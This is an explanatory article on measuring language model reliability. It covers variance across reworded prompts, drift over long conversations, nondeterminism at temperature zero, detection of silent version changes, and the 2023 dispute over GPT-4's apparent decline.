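# Variance across paraphrased prompts and drift over long conversations as measures of language model reliability

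## What a benchmark score leaves out

Paraphrase variance and conversational drift are measures of how dependable a large language model is. Paraphrase variance is the variation in a model's answers that comes from rewording a question without changing what it asks. Conversational drift is a change in a model's accuracy, stated views or adherence to instructions as a conversation gets longer, measured against a stated reference and not justified by new information. Benchmarks, the usual tests of language models, measure neither, because an evaluator asks each question once, in one wording, at the start of a new conversation, and reports the share of correct answers.

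### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. Given a text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At high temperatures improbable tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

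Real services can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, names small rounding differences in the arithmetic, changes in the computing infrastructure and unannounced model updates as possible causes. In theory, a model at temperature 0 gives the same output every time, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes the setting that way.

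A prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. In a chat, a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model retains nothing between turns, so the software sends the conversation history, meaning the earlier messages and replies, with each new message. A question asked at turn 40 therefore reaches the model after 39 turns of other text, which makes it quite a different input from the same question in a fresh conversation.

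### One figure from many questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. In a multiple-choice benchmark, a program checks the model's choices against an answer key. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, so a second language model often grades the responses against a written rubric. The evaluator then divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions. If the model was asked each question once, in one wording and in a new conversation, the result is its single-point accuracy.

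Even a simple benchmark score is ambiguous. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide to AI evaluation. Its summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions from which the set is a sample. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This distinction concerns which questions a score covers, not whether a model would give the same answer if asked a question again.

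Evaluators can measure how much a model's answers vary by asking each question several times. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, recommends this to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation, with the number of trials balanced against the budget. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects to a similar framing in NIST's draft guidance. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of any test protocol because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake.

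The disagreement affects whether an evaluator should repeat questions or add new ones. If the only aim is to narrow the margin of error around an average, an evaluator with a fixed budget can often do as well by adding new questions. But learning whether a model's answers recur requires repetition, because a single answer to each of ten thousand questions doesn't show whether the model would give any of those answers again.

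### Stability and reliability

A model is stable if its answers or behaviour stay the same under a stated change, even if the answers are wrong every time. It is reliable if it behaves correctly or as intended across repetitions, wordings, turns and dates. Stability is therefore one part of reliability.

The literature uses "reliability" inconsistently because the word comes from two traditions. In engineering, it means the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval", under given conditions, according to the international standard that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts. In educational testing, it refers to consistency. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) defines the reliability of test scores as the extent to which they are consistent across occasions of testing, editions of the test and the people who mark it.

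*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve reliability metrics for agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions in a loop. The metrics are designed to be independent of raw accuracy. One of them, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that succeeds in every run scores 1, and one that succeeds in half of its runs scores 0. An agent that fails in every run also scores 1, which is sensible for a measure of stability but is the reason to report accuracy next to it.

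Two measures of reliability from test theory apply directly to language models. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same examinee takes the same test on separate occasions. For a model, this means sending the identical prompt again in a separate session with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on two versions of a test that cover the same content in different words, as when an examination board writes a second paper for candidates who missed the first. For a model, this means using a set of reworded prompts.

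The analogy with school exams is imperfect in one respect. When a pupil's mark depends on which version of an exam she sat, examiners treat the difference as measurement error and try to make the versions more alike. But users of a language model ask questions in their own words, and a model whose answers depend on the phrasing will give some of them worse answers than others. Variation across paraphrased prompts is therefore partly a property of the model.

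Test theory also distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Lin's review illustrates both with thermometers. A thermometer that gives a healthy person three readings in a row of 98.6, 103.2 and 95.1 degrees Fahrenheit is too unreliable to detect fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water reliably gives its maximum reading, but that reading is not a valid measure of the water's temperature. Unreliability limits validity, because the correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability coefficient. A questionnaire with a coefficient of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. High reliability does not guarantee any validity, so a test with a coefficient of 1 may still measure nothing of interest.

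### Four changes under which to compare answers

An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer holds can change four things.

The simplest comparison is repetition, where the identical prompt goes to the same version of the model again. Any differences are run-to-run noise.

Rewording replaces a prompt with another from its paraphrase set, a group of wordings that someone has checked to make sure they all ask for the same thing. The changes can be very small. Lin's review describes how Oh and Demberg relabelled the options in a series of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed. This check matters because not every small edit is a paraphrase. Lin's workflow article also cites a test of reasoning about false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was on a box instead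 of in it. That result may expose shallow reasoning, but it does not measure paraphrase variance, because the edit changes the situation the question describes.

A third comparison places the same question or instruction early in one conversation and late in another, or has the user supply a task piece by piece. This requires a multi-turn evaluation, which uses a series of messages instead of a single fixed prompt.

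Finally, a benchmark score leaves out the date of the test. A provider can change a model, or the system around it, without changing its name, so answers to the same prompt may differ between March and September. Lin remarks that this kind of instability has no parallel in classical testing.

The noise between repeated runs of the same prompt is also present in the other three kinds of variation. If a model gives a new answer to a reworded question, the wording may be responsible, or the model may have been going to answer differently anyway. Only repeated runs of both wordings can separate the two explanations. The same holds for a new answer at turn 40 or six months later.

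### Two models with the same score

Two models can get the same benchmark score even if only one of them is sensitive to wording. Suppose 100 questions each have ten wordings. Model A answers 80 of the questions correctly in all ten wordings and the other 20 in none. Model B answers every question correctly in eight wordings and incorrectly in two, and its errors are spread evenly, so it misses 20 questions in each wording. A benchmark that uses only one of the ten wordings would give both models 80 percent.

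In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define measures that distinguish the two models. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording tested, and any-wording accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one. They also compute a majority vote, which takes the most frequent result across the wordings of each question.

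| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in any one wording | 80% | 80% |
| Average over ten wordings | 80% | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Any-wording accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Majority vote over ten wordings | 80% | 100% |

Which model is better depends on the use. The Princeton researchers favour model A's pattern, at least for systems that act without supervision, because if failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, an operator can route those tasks elsewhere. Operators can't do this when failures are unpredictable. But model B has an advantage the researchers don't discuss. An operator who makes ten calls per question and takes the most common answer gets every answer right with model B, but gains nothing from doing the same with model A. Someone who asks model B a question in two randomly chosen wordings will also see one right and one wrong answer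 about 36 percent of the time, and this conflict is a warning that model A's mistakes don't produce.

The strict accuracy in the table also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. With wordings drawn at random from the ten for each question, model B would score about 62 percent on two wordings, about 47 percent on three, and zero on nine or ten. A strict accuracy therefore means little unless the number of wordings is reported with it. Any-wording accuracy tends to rise with more wordings, because each one gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that guessed independently among four options in each of ten wordings would get at least one correct answer on 94 percent of questions. Faghih and colleagues use free-form answers, which are much harder to get right by luck.

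Real models fall between A and B. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 or the Qwen 3 family. Rewording typically moved overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but for some models it changed the label of up to 23 percent of questions. NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems were closer to model A, with more consistency on each question and more variation between questions, while results on the logic problems were closer to model B.

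The total variance of the scores in that comparison is the sum of the variance between questions and the variance within them. In the constructed example, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models, but all of it is between questions for model A and within questions for model B.

### A small error rate over fifty turns

Small error rates compound over long conversations. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 percent of turns and each turn is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n turns without an error is then 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90 percent for ten turns and about 61 percent for fifty. Roughly two in five fifty-turn conversations would therefore contain at least one error, although 99 percent of individual replies are correct. For 95 percent of fifty-turn conversations to be error-free, the model would need an error rate of about 0.1 percent per turn.

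There are good reasons to doubt the assumption that errors at different turns are independent. Earlier replies become part of the input for later ones, which, as Lin's review explains, pushes the model to keep the conversation coherent. A mistake at turn 5 may return at turns 6, 7 and 8 because the model is continuing a text that already contains it. Errors then cluster in some conversations, while others have none.

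A 1 percent error rate at each turn can leave anywhere from 50 to 99 percent of fifty-turn conversations error-free, depending on how the errors are distributed. If 1 percent of conversations go wrong on every turn and the rest never do, 99 percent are error-free. If no conversation contains more than one error, half are error-free. If errors occur independently, the share is about 61 percent.

The error rate may also change during a conversation. Lin reports that stability within a session decreases as the context window fills. If the error rate rose linearly from 1 percent at the first turn to 3 percent at the fiftieth, and turns were otherwise independent, about 36 percent of fifty-turn conversations would be free of error. A benchmark that opens a new conversation for every question estimates the error rate only for the first turn. Adding questions makes that estimate more precise but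 does not measure the error rate at later turns.

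## The same prompt asked again, minutes or months apart

Two runs of an identical prompt can differ because the software may pick different tokens at random, the arithmetic behind the probabilities may come out slightly differently, or the provider may have changed the system between runs. The first two cause differences even between requests a minute apart, while a system change shows up only when comparing runs from different dates.

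### Sampling

Before each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73 percent at T = 1, 81 percent at T = 0.7 and 99.995 percent at T = 0.1. At T = 0, where the formula has no value, the software makes no random choice.

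A reply of 500 tokens involves 500 token choices, and each one affects the probabilities of everything after it. At ordinary temperatures, a long reply almost never recurs word for word. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran prompts such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

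### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Once the random choice is removed, the remaining differences come from arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces them step by step.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition rounds, the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one experiment, eight numbers whose true sum is zero were added in 10,000 random orders and gave 102 different totals.

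A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and rounding makes its logits depend slightly on the order of addition. Horace He rejects the usual explanation that this order varies because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and the operations that generate a reply don't normally add numbers in the order in which cores finish. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would give the same replies both times.

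The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't control. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the subtotals. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and therefore the logits.

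This usually makes no difference, because the leading token is well ahead. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. The effect is hardest to remove in attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. There, the order of addition can also depend on how the server splits a long prompt and how much of it is already in memory.

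Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the standard GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

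Both birthplaces are correct, so that split is harmless. Such differences may matter more for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter responses significantly. In reasoning models, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of working and affect accuracy.

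### The cost of identical output

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't use the optimisations suited to each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention routine. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code.

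Later estimates vary widely because they measure different things. *LLM-42* (2026) considers a server that is already handling ten ordinary requests. If an eleventh requires deterministic output, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, and tokens generated per second fall by 56 percent. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of the deterministic system it describes, reports an added delay of only about 1.8 percent. *CoRun* (2026) avoids full batch invariance by padding batches to controlled sizes, and reports 15 to 324 percent more output per second than batch-invariant systems. The gain is greatest when many users are active at once and all need deterministic replies.

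vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes, but these don't yet cover every case. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server split prompts and its reuse of earlier computation, and found differing logits in both programs' deterministic modes. A differing logit changes the text only if it changes which token the software picks, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean a changed answer.

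Deterministic output makes an experiment easier to reproduce, but it hides near-ties, because a server can give the same reply 1,000 times even when another token was almost as probable. An evaluator who wants to know how firmly a model favours an answer learns more from repeated runs at a temperature above zero.

### Counting different texts

Nicholson measured how much the outputs of two small models varied when the same prompt was repeated at temperature 0. The models were gpt-4o-mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and llama3.1-8b, which Nicholson ran locally. The main measure was the unique fraction, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. It averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

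In 30 runs, a unique fraction of 0.24 means about seven distinct texts. It doesn't follow that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time, as Nicholson interprets it. If one text appeared 24 times and six others once each, two randomly chosen runs would differ 37 percent of the time. If the seven texts were about equally common, two runs would differ 89 percent of the time. In the Feynman experiment, an extreme case, the unique fraction was only 0.08, but the most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000, so at least 92 percent of pairs of runs differed.

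The result for llama3.1-8b is also hard to reconcile with He's explanation. Nicholson reports running the model on a single GPU, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, so changes in batch size can't have caused the variation. Nicholson does not identify the cause.

Both measurements concern wording, but two texts can differ in many words and still give the same answer. To check whether the answers differ, an evaluator needs questions with short answers that can be marked right or wrong.

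### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on ChatGPT. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access papers in nine marketing and management journals, and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the original paper's finding. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in the same words, first in mid-2024 and again in mid-2025.

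| Result | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some correct, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The model behind ChatGPT changed between the two tests, so the improvement reflects the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini. It doesn't show how either model behaves over a year. The study also reports no temperature setting, so we can't separate the effects of sampling from the arithmetic effects that remain at temperature 0.

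Cicek and colleagues emphasise that more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer in 2025. GPT-5 mini got about half of those hypotheses wrong every time, so its answers to them were perfectly stable. Only 13.2 percent of all the hypotheses received both right and wrong answers.

Most of the stable errors probably come from a tendency to answer "true". GPT-5 mini was correct only 16.4 percent of the time on hypotheses that the original studies had not supported. Its overall accuracy was 80 percent, so the studies must have supported at least 76 percent of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been correct all ten times on at least 76 percent of them, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers adjust for chance by comparing the model with a coin toss, which is a much easier standard.

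### At least one success, or success every time

Two common measures summarise repeated runs in opposite ways. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and its runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a success rate of 0.8, the two measures diverge quickly.

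| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | more than 99.99% | 10.7% |

Pass@k suits tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, a programmer with good automated tests can generate five versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k is more suitable when every run has consequences, such as when a model handles customer refunds without human review.

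The formulas apply to one question at a time, and putting a benchmark's average accuracy into them can be badly misleading. GPT-5 mini's average in the hypothesis study was 80 percent. If its chance of success had been 0.8 on every hypothesis, it would have been correct all ten times on about 11 percent of them and at least once on practically all. It was actually correct all ten times on 72.9 percent and at least once on 86.1 percent. The model nearly always got some hypotheses right and nearly always got others wrong, so allowing ten attempts raised its score much less than the pass@k formula predicts, and requiring ten successes lowered it much less than predicted.

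An evaluator should therefore calculate both measures for each question and then average each measure across questions. With c successes in n runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give an estimate of 56/120, or 47 percent, for pass^3. Cubing the observed success rate gives 51 percent, and this method overestimates on average because a small sample exaggerates how much success rates vary. For pass@k, the evaluator makes the same calculation with the failures and subtracts the result from 1.

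### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. The best-known study of version change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

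A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, questioned some of the study's methods and argued that many people had misread its results, which showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour rather than a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in an expensive initial round of training, and developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, so it may stop displaying an ability it still has. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the correct answer. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed which answer it guessed.

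The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code that stopped the code from running. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52 to 70 percent.

The revision also added 500 composite numbers to the prime test, and the March version still scored 84 percent. It couldn't have done that by always answering "prime", but the score isn't strong evidence that it could test for primes. The critics had used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas the revision drew composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A program that rejected numbers with those endings and called all others prime would also score about 84 percent. The researchers did read eight of the March version's answers,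 and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

Some of the drop certainly came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version did so, in replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version's replies averaged four characters. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 percent.

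The critics were right that the study couldn't establish a loss of capability. Establishing that would require searching for the prompt that gets the best performance from each version. The critics also accepted that a change in behaviour can break software built around the old version, whatever the model could still do with a different prompt. The change in behaviour is therefore the relevant result for measuring reliability.

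### Tracking models between announced versions

The March and June models were separate versions with separate labels. Changes are harder to detect when the label stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each a connection through which a provider offers a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

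These log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so for each endpoint the researchers calculated how far each token's average moved between the 24 readings before a given time and the 24 after it. They reported a change only if the movement was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

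No provider confirmed a specific change. Two declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, or show whether answers became better or worse. In laboratory tests, however, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions. It works only where the provider reveals log probabilities, which 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace did.

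A model's performance may also vary while its version stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant trend over time. But the average for each set of ten answers rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns. These patterns explained about 20 percent of the variance in those averages and had a range of 0.14 from peak to trough.

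The 20 percent figure applies to averages of ten answers. Averaging removes about nine-tenths of the run-to-run noise, so the cycles would explain only around 2 percent of the variance in single answers. The study used one problem and one model, and its suggested explanation, that providers use less computation when servers are busy, is untested. In a smaller test over five days, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average performance was relatively stable, although the model responded faster at the weekend.

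Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same version of GPT-4o over the same months and detected no change. The two results are compatible because Chauvin's team compared one full day with the next, which largely cancels out a daily cycle, and used a threshold too high to detect small weekly swings.

### Separating version change from noise

An evaluator can separate random variation from the effects of a version change by running a fixed set of prompts several times on every test date, with the same settings. Runs from the same date show how much answers vary without a version change. If answers from different dates disagree more often than answers from the same date, something has changed between the dates.

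A single run on each date isn't enough to show that a model has changed. If a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly on both dates, on average 32 percent of its answers will switch between right and wrong even though the model is the same.

For one of their tasks, a set of 1,506 opinion-poll questions, Chen and colleagues compared the change between model versions with the variation between runs of the same version. Between March and June, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of the March version's answers differed, as did 7.0 percent of the June version's. The average of the two is 4.9 percent, so run-to-run noise doesn't account for about 22 percentage points of the change.

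There is an exact reason for subtracting the average. Let pₐ be the probability of answer a on the first date and qₐ its probability on the second. The rate of disagreement between dates, minus the average rate within dates, equals

½ Σₐ (pₐ − qₐ)²

The disagreement rate between runs from different dates, minus the average rate between runs from the same date, is zero if the success probabilities are the same on both dates and positive otherwise. If a question's success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, runs from different dates disagree 50 percent of the time and runs from the same date disagree 41 percent of the time on average, a difference of 9 percentage points.

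Comparing answers to the same prompt can reveal changes that average accuracy misses. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed. Some of those changes were noise, and much of the rest must have been new errors offsetting new correct answers, or one wrong answer replacing another.

The evaluator can use a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. For each question, a program pools the runs from both dates, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the excess. It repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled results at least as large as the real one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also treats change detection as a hypothesis test, in which a detector must balance false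 alarms against missed changes while using few queries.

More runs let the evaluator detect smaller changes. With 100 questions, a success rate of 0.8 on each and one run per date, the standard error of the change in average accuracy is 5.7 percentage points. With ten runs per date, it falls to 1.8 points. For any single question, it is still 18 points with ten runs, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 on one question could easily be noise.

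Tschisgale and Wulff's results are a reason to spread the runs over different hours and days, since tests on a Monday morning and a Saturday night might differ even if the model version hasn't changed. The grading also has to stay constant. If another language model grades the answers, its provider may update it between the two dates, so the evaluator should store the original answers and grade both sets at the same time with the same version.

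## How variance across paraphrases is measured

Measuring paraphrase variance takes more preparation than measuring run-to-run noise, because someone has to write the paraphrases and check that they mean the same thing as the original prompt. Faghih and colleagues describe a full procedure, from writing the paraphrases to grading the answers.

### Building a paraphrase set

The researchers took questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder maths problems). They then instructed GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question several times, either by changing its structure, such as the order of clauses, or by using a particular tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

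The first filter removed near-copies. For each paraphrase, a program counted the words it shared with the original and divided that count by the length of the shorter text. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8.

The next two filters checked meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions were interchangeable, and a smaller model estimated whether each version entailed, or logically implied, the other. A paraphrase had to pass in both directions, because one-way entailment suggests that the rewriting added or dropped a detail.

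Five human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the filters on 98.0 percent of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4 percent of the GSM8K pairs. Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can badly distort strict accuracy, since one wrong answer fails the whole question. If 7.6 percent of paraphrases changed the problem, independently of one another, 47 percent of sets of eight would contain at least one faulty paraphrase.

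Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7 percent. They conclude that stricter filtering doesn't affect their findings. This holds for GPT-3.5, whose majority answer differed from its original answer on about 12.7 percent of questions under either filter, but the stricter filter lowered that share from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases probably caused a third to a half of these two models' apparent instability on GSM8K.

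### Labelling the answers

Thirteen models, four from OpenAI and nine with open weights, answered every wording with deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice of tokens. Four of the models also judged the answers to the factual questions, labelling each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three of the four judges agreed on it, including both OpenAI judges. For the maths questions, a program converted equivalent forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, to the same value and then compared the final answers.

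The choice of labels affects how stable a model appears. On MATH-500, Llama 3 8B's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a problem received different labels 11 percent of the time when the only labels were correct and incorrect, and 45 percent of the time when each distinct numerical answer had its own label. The second figure was higher because the model often gave several different wrong answers to the same problem.

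### From labels to measures

Suppose a question has its original wording and nine paraphrases. A model answers six of the ten wordings correctly, answers three incorrectly, including the original, and declines to answer one. Faghih and colleagues' measures apply to this question as follows.

| Measure | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original label differs from the majority label | Mismatch |
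| Flip rates | Share of originally correct questions that the majority vote gets wrong, and share of the others that it gets right | Gain |
| Share of mixed sets | Share of questions with more than one label across wordings | Mixed |
| Mode share | Share of wordings with the most common label | 60% |
| Pairwise disagreement | Chance that two randomly drawn wordings have different labels | 54% |
| Normalised entropy | Spread of the labels, with 0 for a single label | 0.41 |
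| Strict accuracy | Share of questions correct in every wording | Fail |
| Any-wording accuracy | Share of questions correct in at least one wording | Pass |

If pₗ is the share of wordings with label l, and k is the number of paraphrases, then

pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σₗ pₗ²

normalised entropy = −(1 / log k) Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

The division by log k makes entropy hard to compare between questions with different numbers of paraphrases. With 18 paraphrases and the same proportions of labels, the entropy in the example would be 0.31 instead of 0.41. Pairwise disagreement doesn't have this problem and is easier to interpret.

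Of these measures, the share of mixed sets is the most sensitive to a single odd answer. A question with nine correct answers and one incorrect counts as mixed, and so does a question with five of each, but pairwise disagreement is 18 percent for the first and 50 percent for the second.

### Opposite changes cancel in the average

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4 percent by majority vote. Although these scores are nearly identical, the majority label differed from the original label on 13.9 percent of questions, and 29.7 percent of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. An evaluator who compared only the two scores would miss this variation.

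The majority vote was wrong or missing for 11.3 percent of the questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, and correct for 7.2 percent of the others. These flip rates produced almost the same number of changes because the second group was larger. Out of 1,040 questions, GPT-4.1 lost 45 correct answers and gained 46, a net gain of one.

Faghih and colleagues describe the stable score as a by-product of offsetting errors. But if the paraphrases are about as difficult as the original questions, the model should gain roughly as many correct answers as it loses, however many answers change. A small change in accuracy therefore shows that the new wordings are about equally hard, but it is weak evidence of how consistently the model answers individual questions.

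The exact share of mixed sets is uncertain because the study's figures disagree. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the main results give 29.7 percent, but the appendix gives 33.9 percent for questions the model originally answered correctly and 42.1 percent for the rest, or about 39 percent overall. The appendix also gives two strict accuracies for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0 and 87.2 percent. With only two labels, the share of mixed sets equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy. Any-wording accuracy was 96.5 percent, so a strict accuracy of 70.0 percent implies that 26.5 percent of sets were mixed. This matches the appendix's other figures, but the main results give 15.1 percent.

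### Changes that involve no correct answer

The mismatch rate also counts changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Readers can calculate the number of changes of each kind from the published percentages.

| Change from original label to majority label | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer lost | 45 | 8 | 22 |
| Correct answer gained | 46 | 3 | 22 |
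| Between incorrect and not attempted | 54 | 213 | 45 |
| All changes | 145 | 224 | 89 |
| Questions | 1,040 | 1,026 | 385 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 21.8% | 23.1% |

Qwen 3 1.7B correctly answered 11 SimpleQA questions, about 1 percent, in their original wording. Its mismatch rate of 21.8 percent came almost entirely from questions where it gave a wrong answer to one version and declined to answer another. Faghih and colleagues single out the same model on TruthfulQA because its accuracy didn't change even though 23.1 percent of its labels did. In about half of those changes, neither response was correct.

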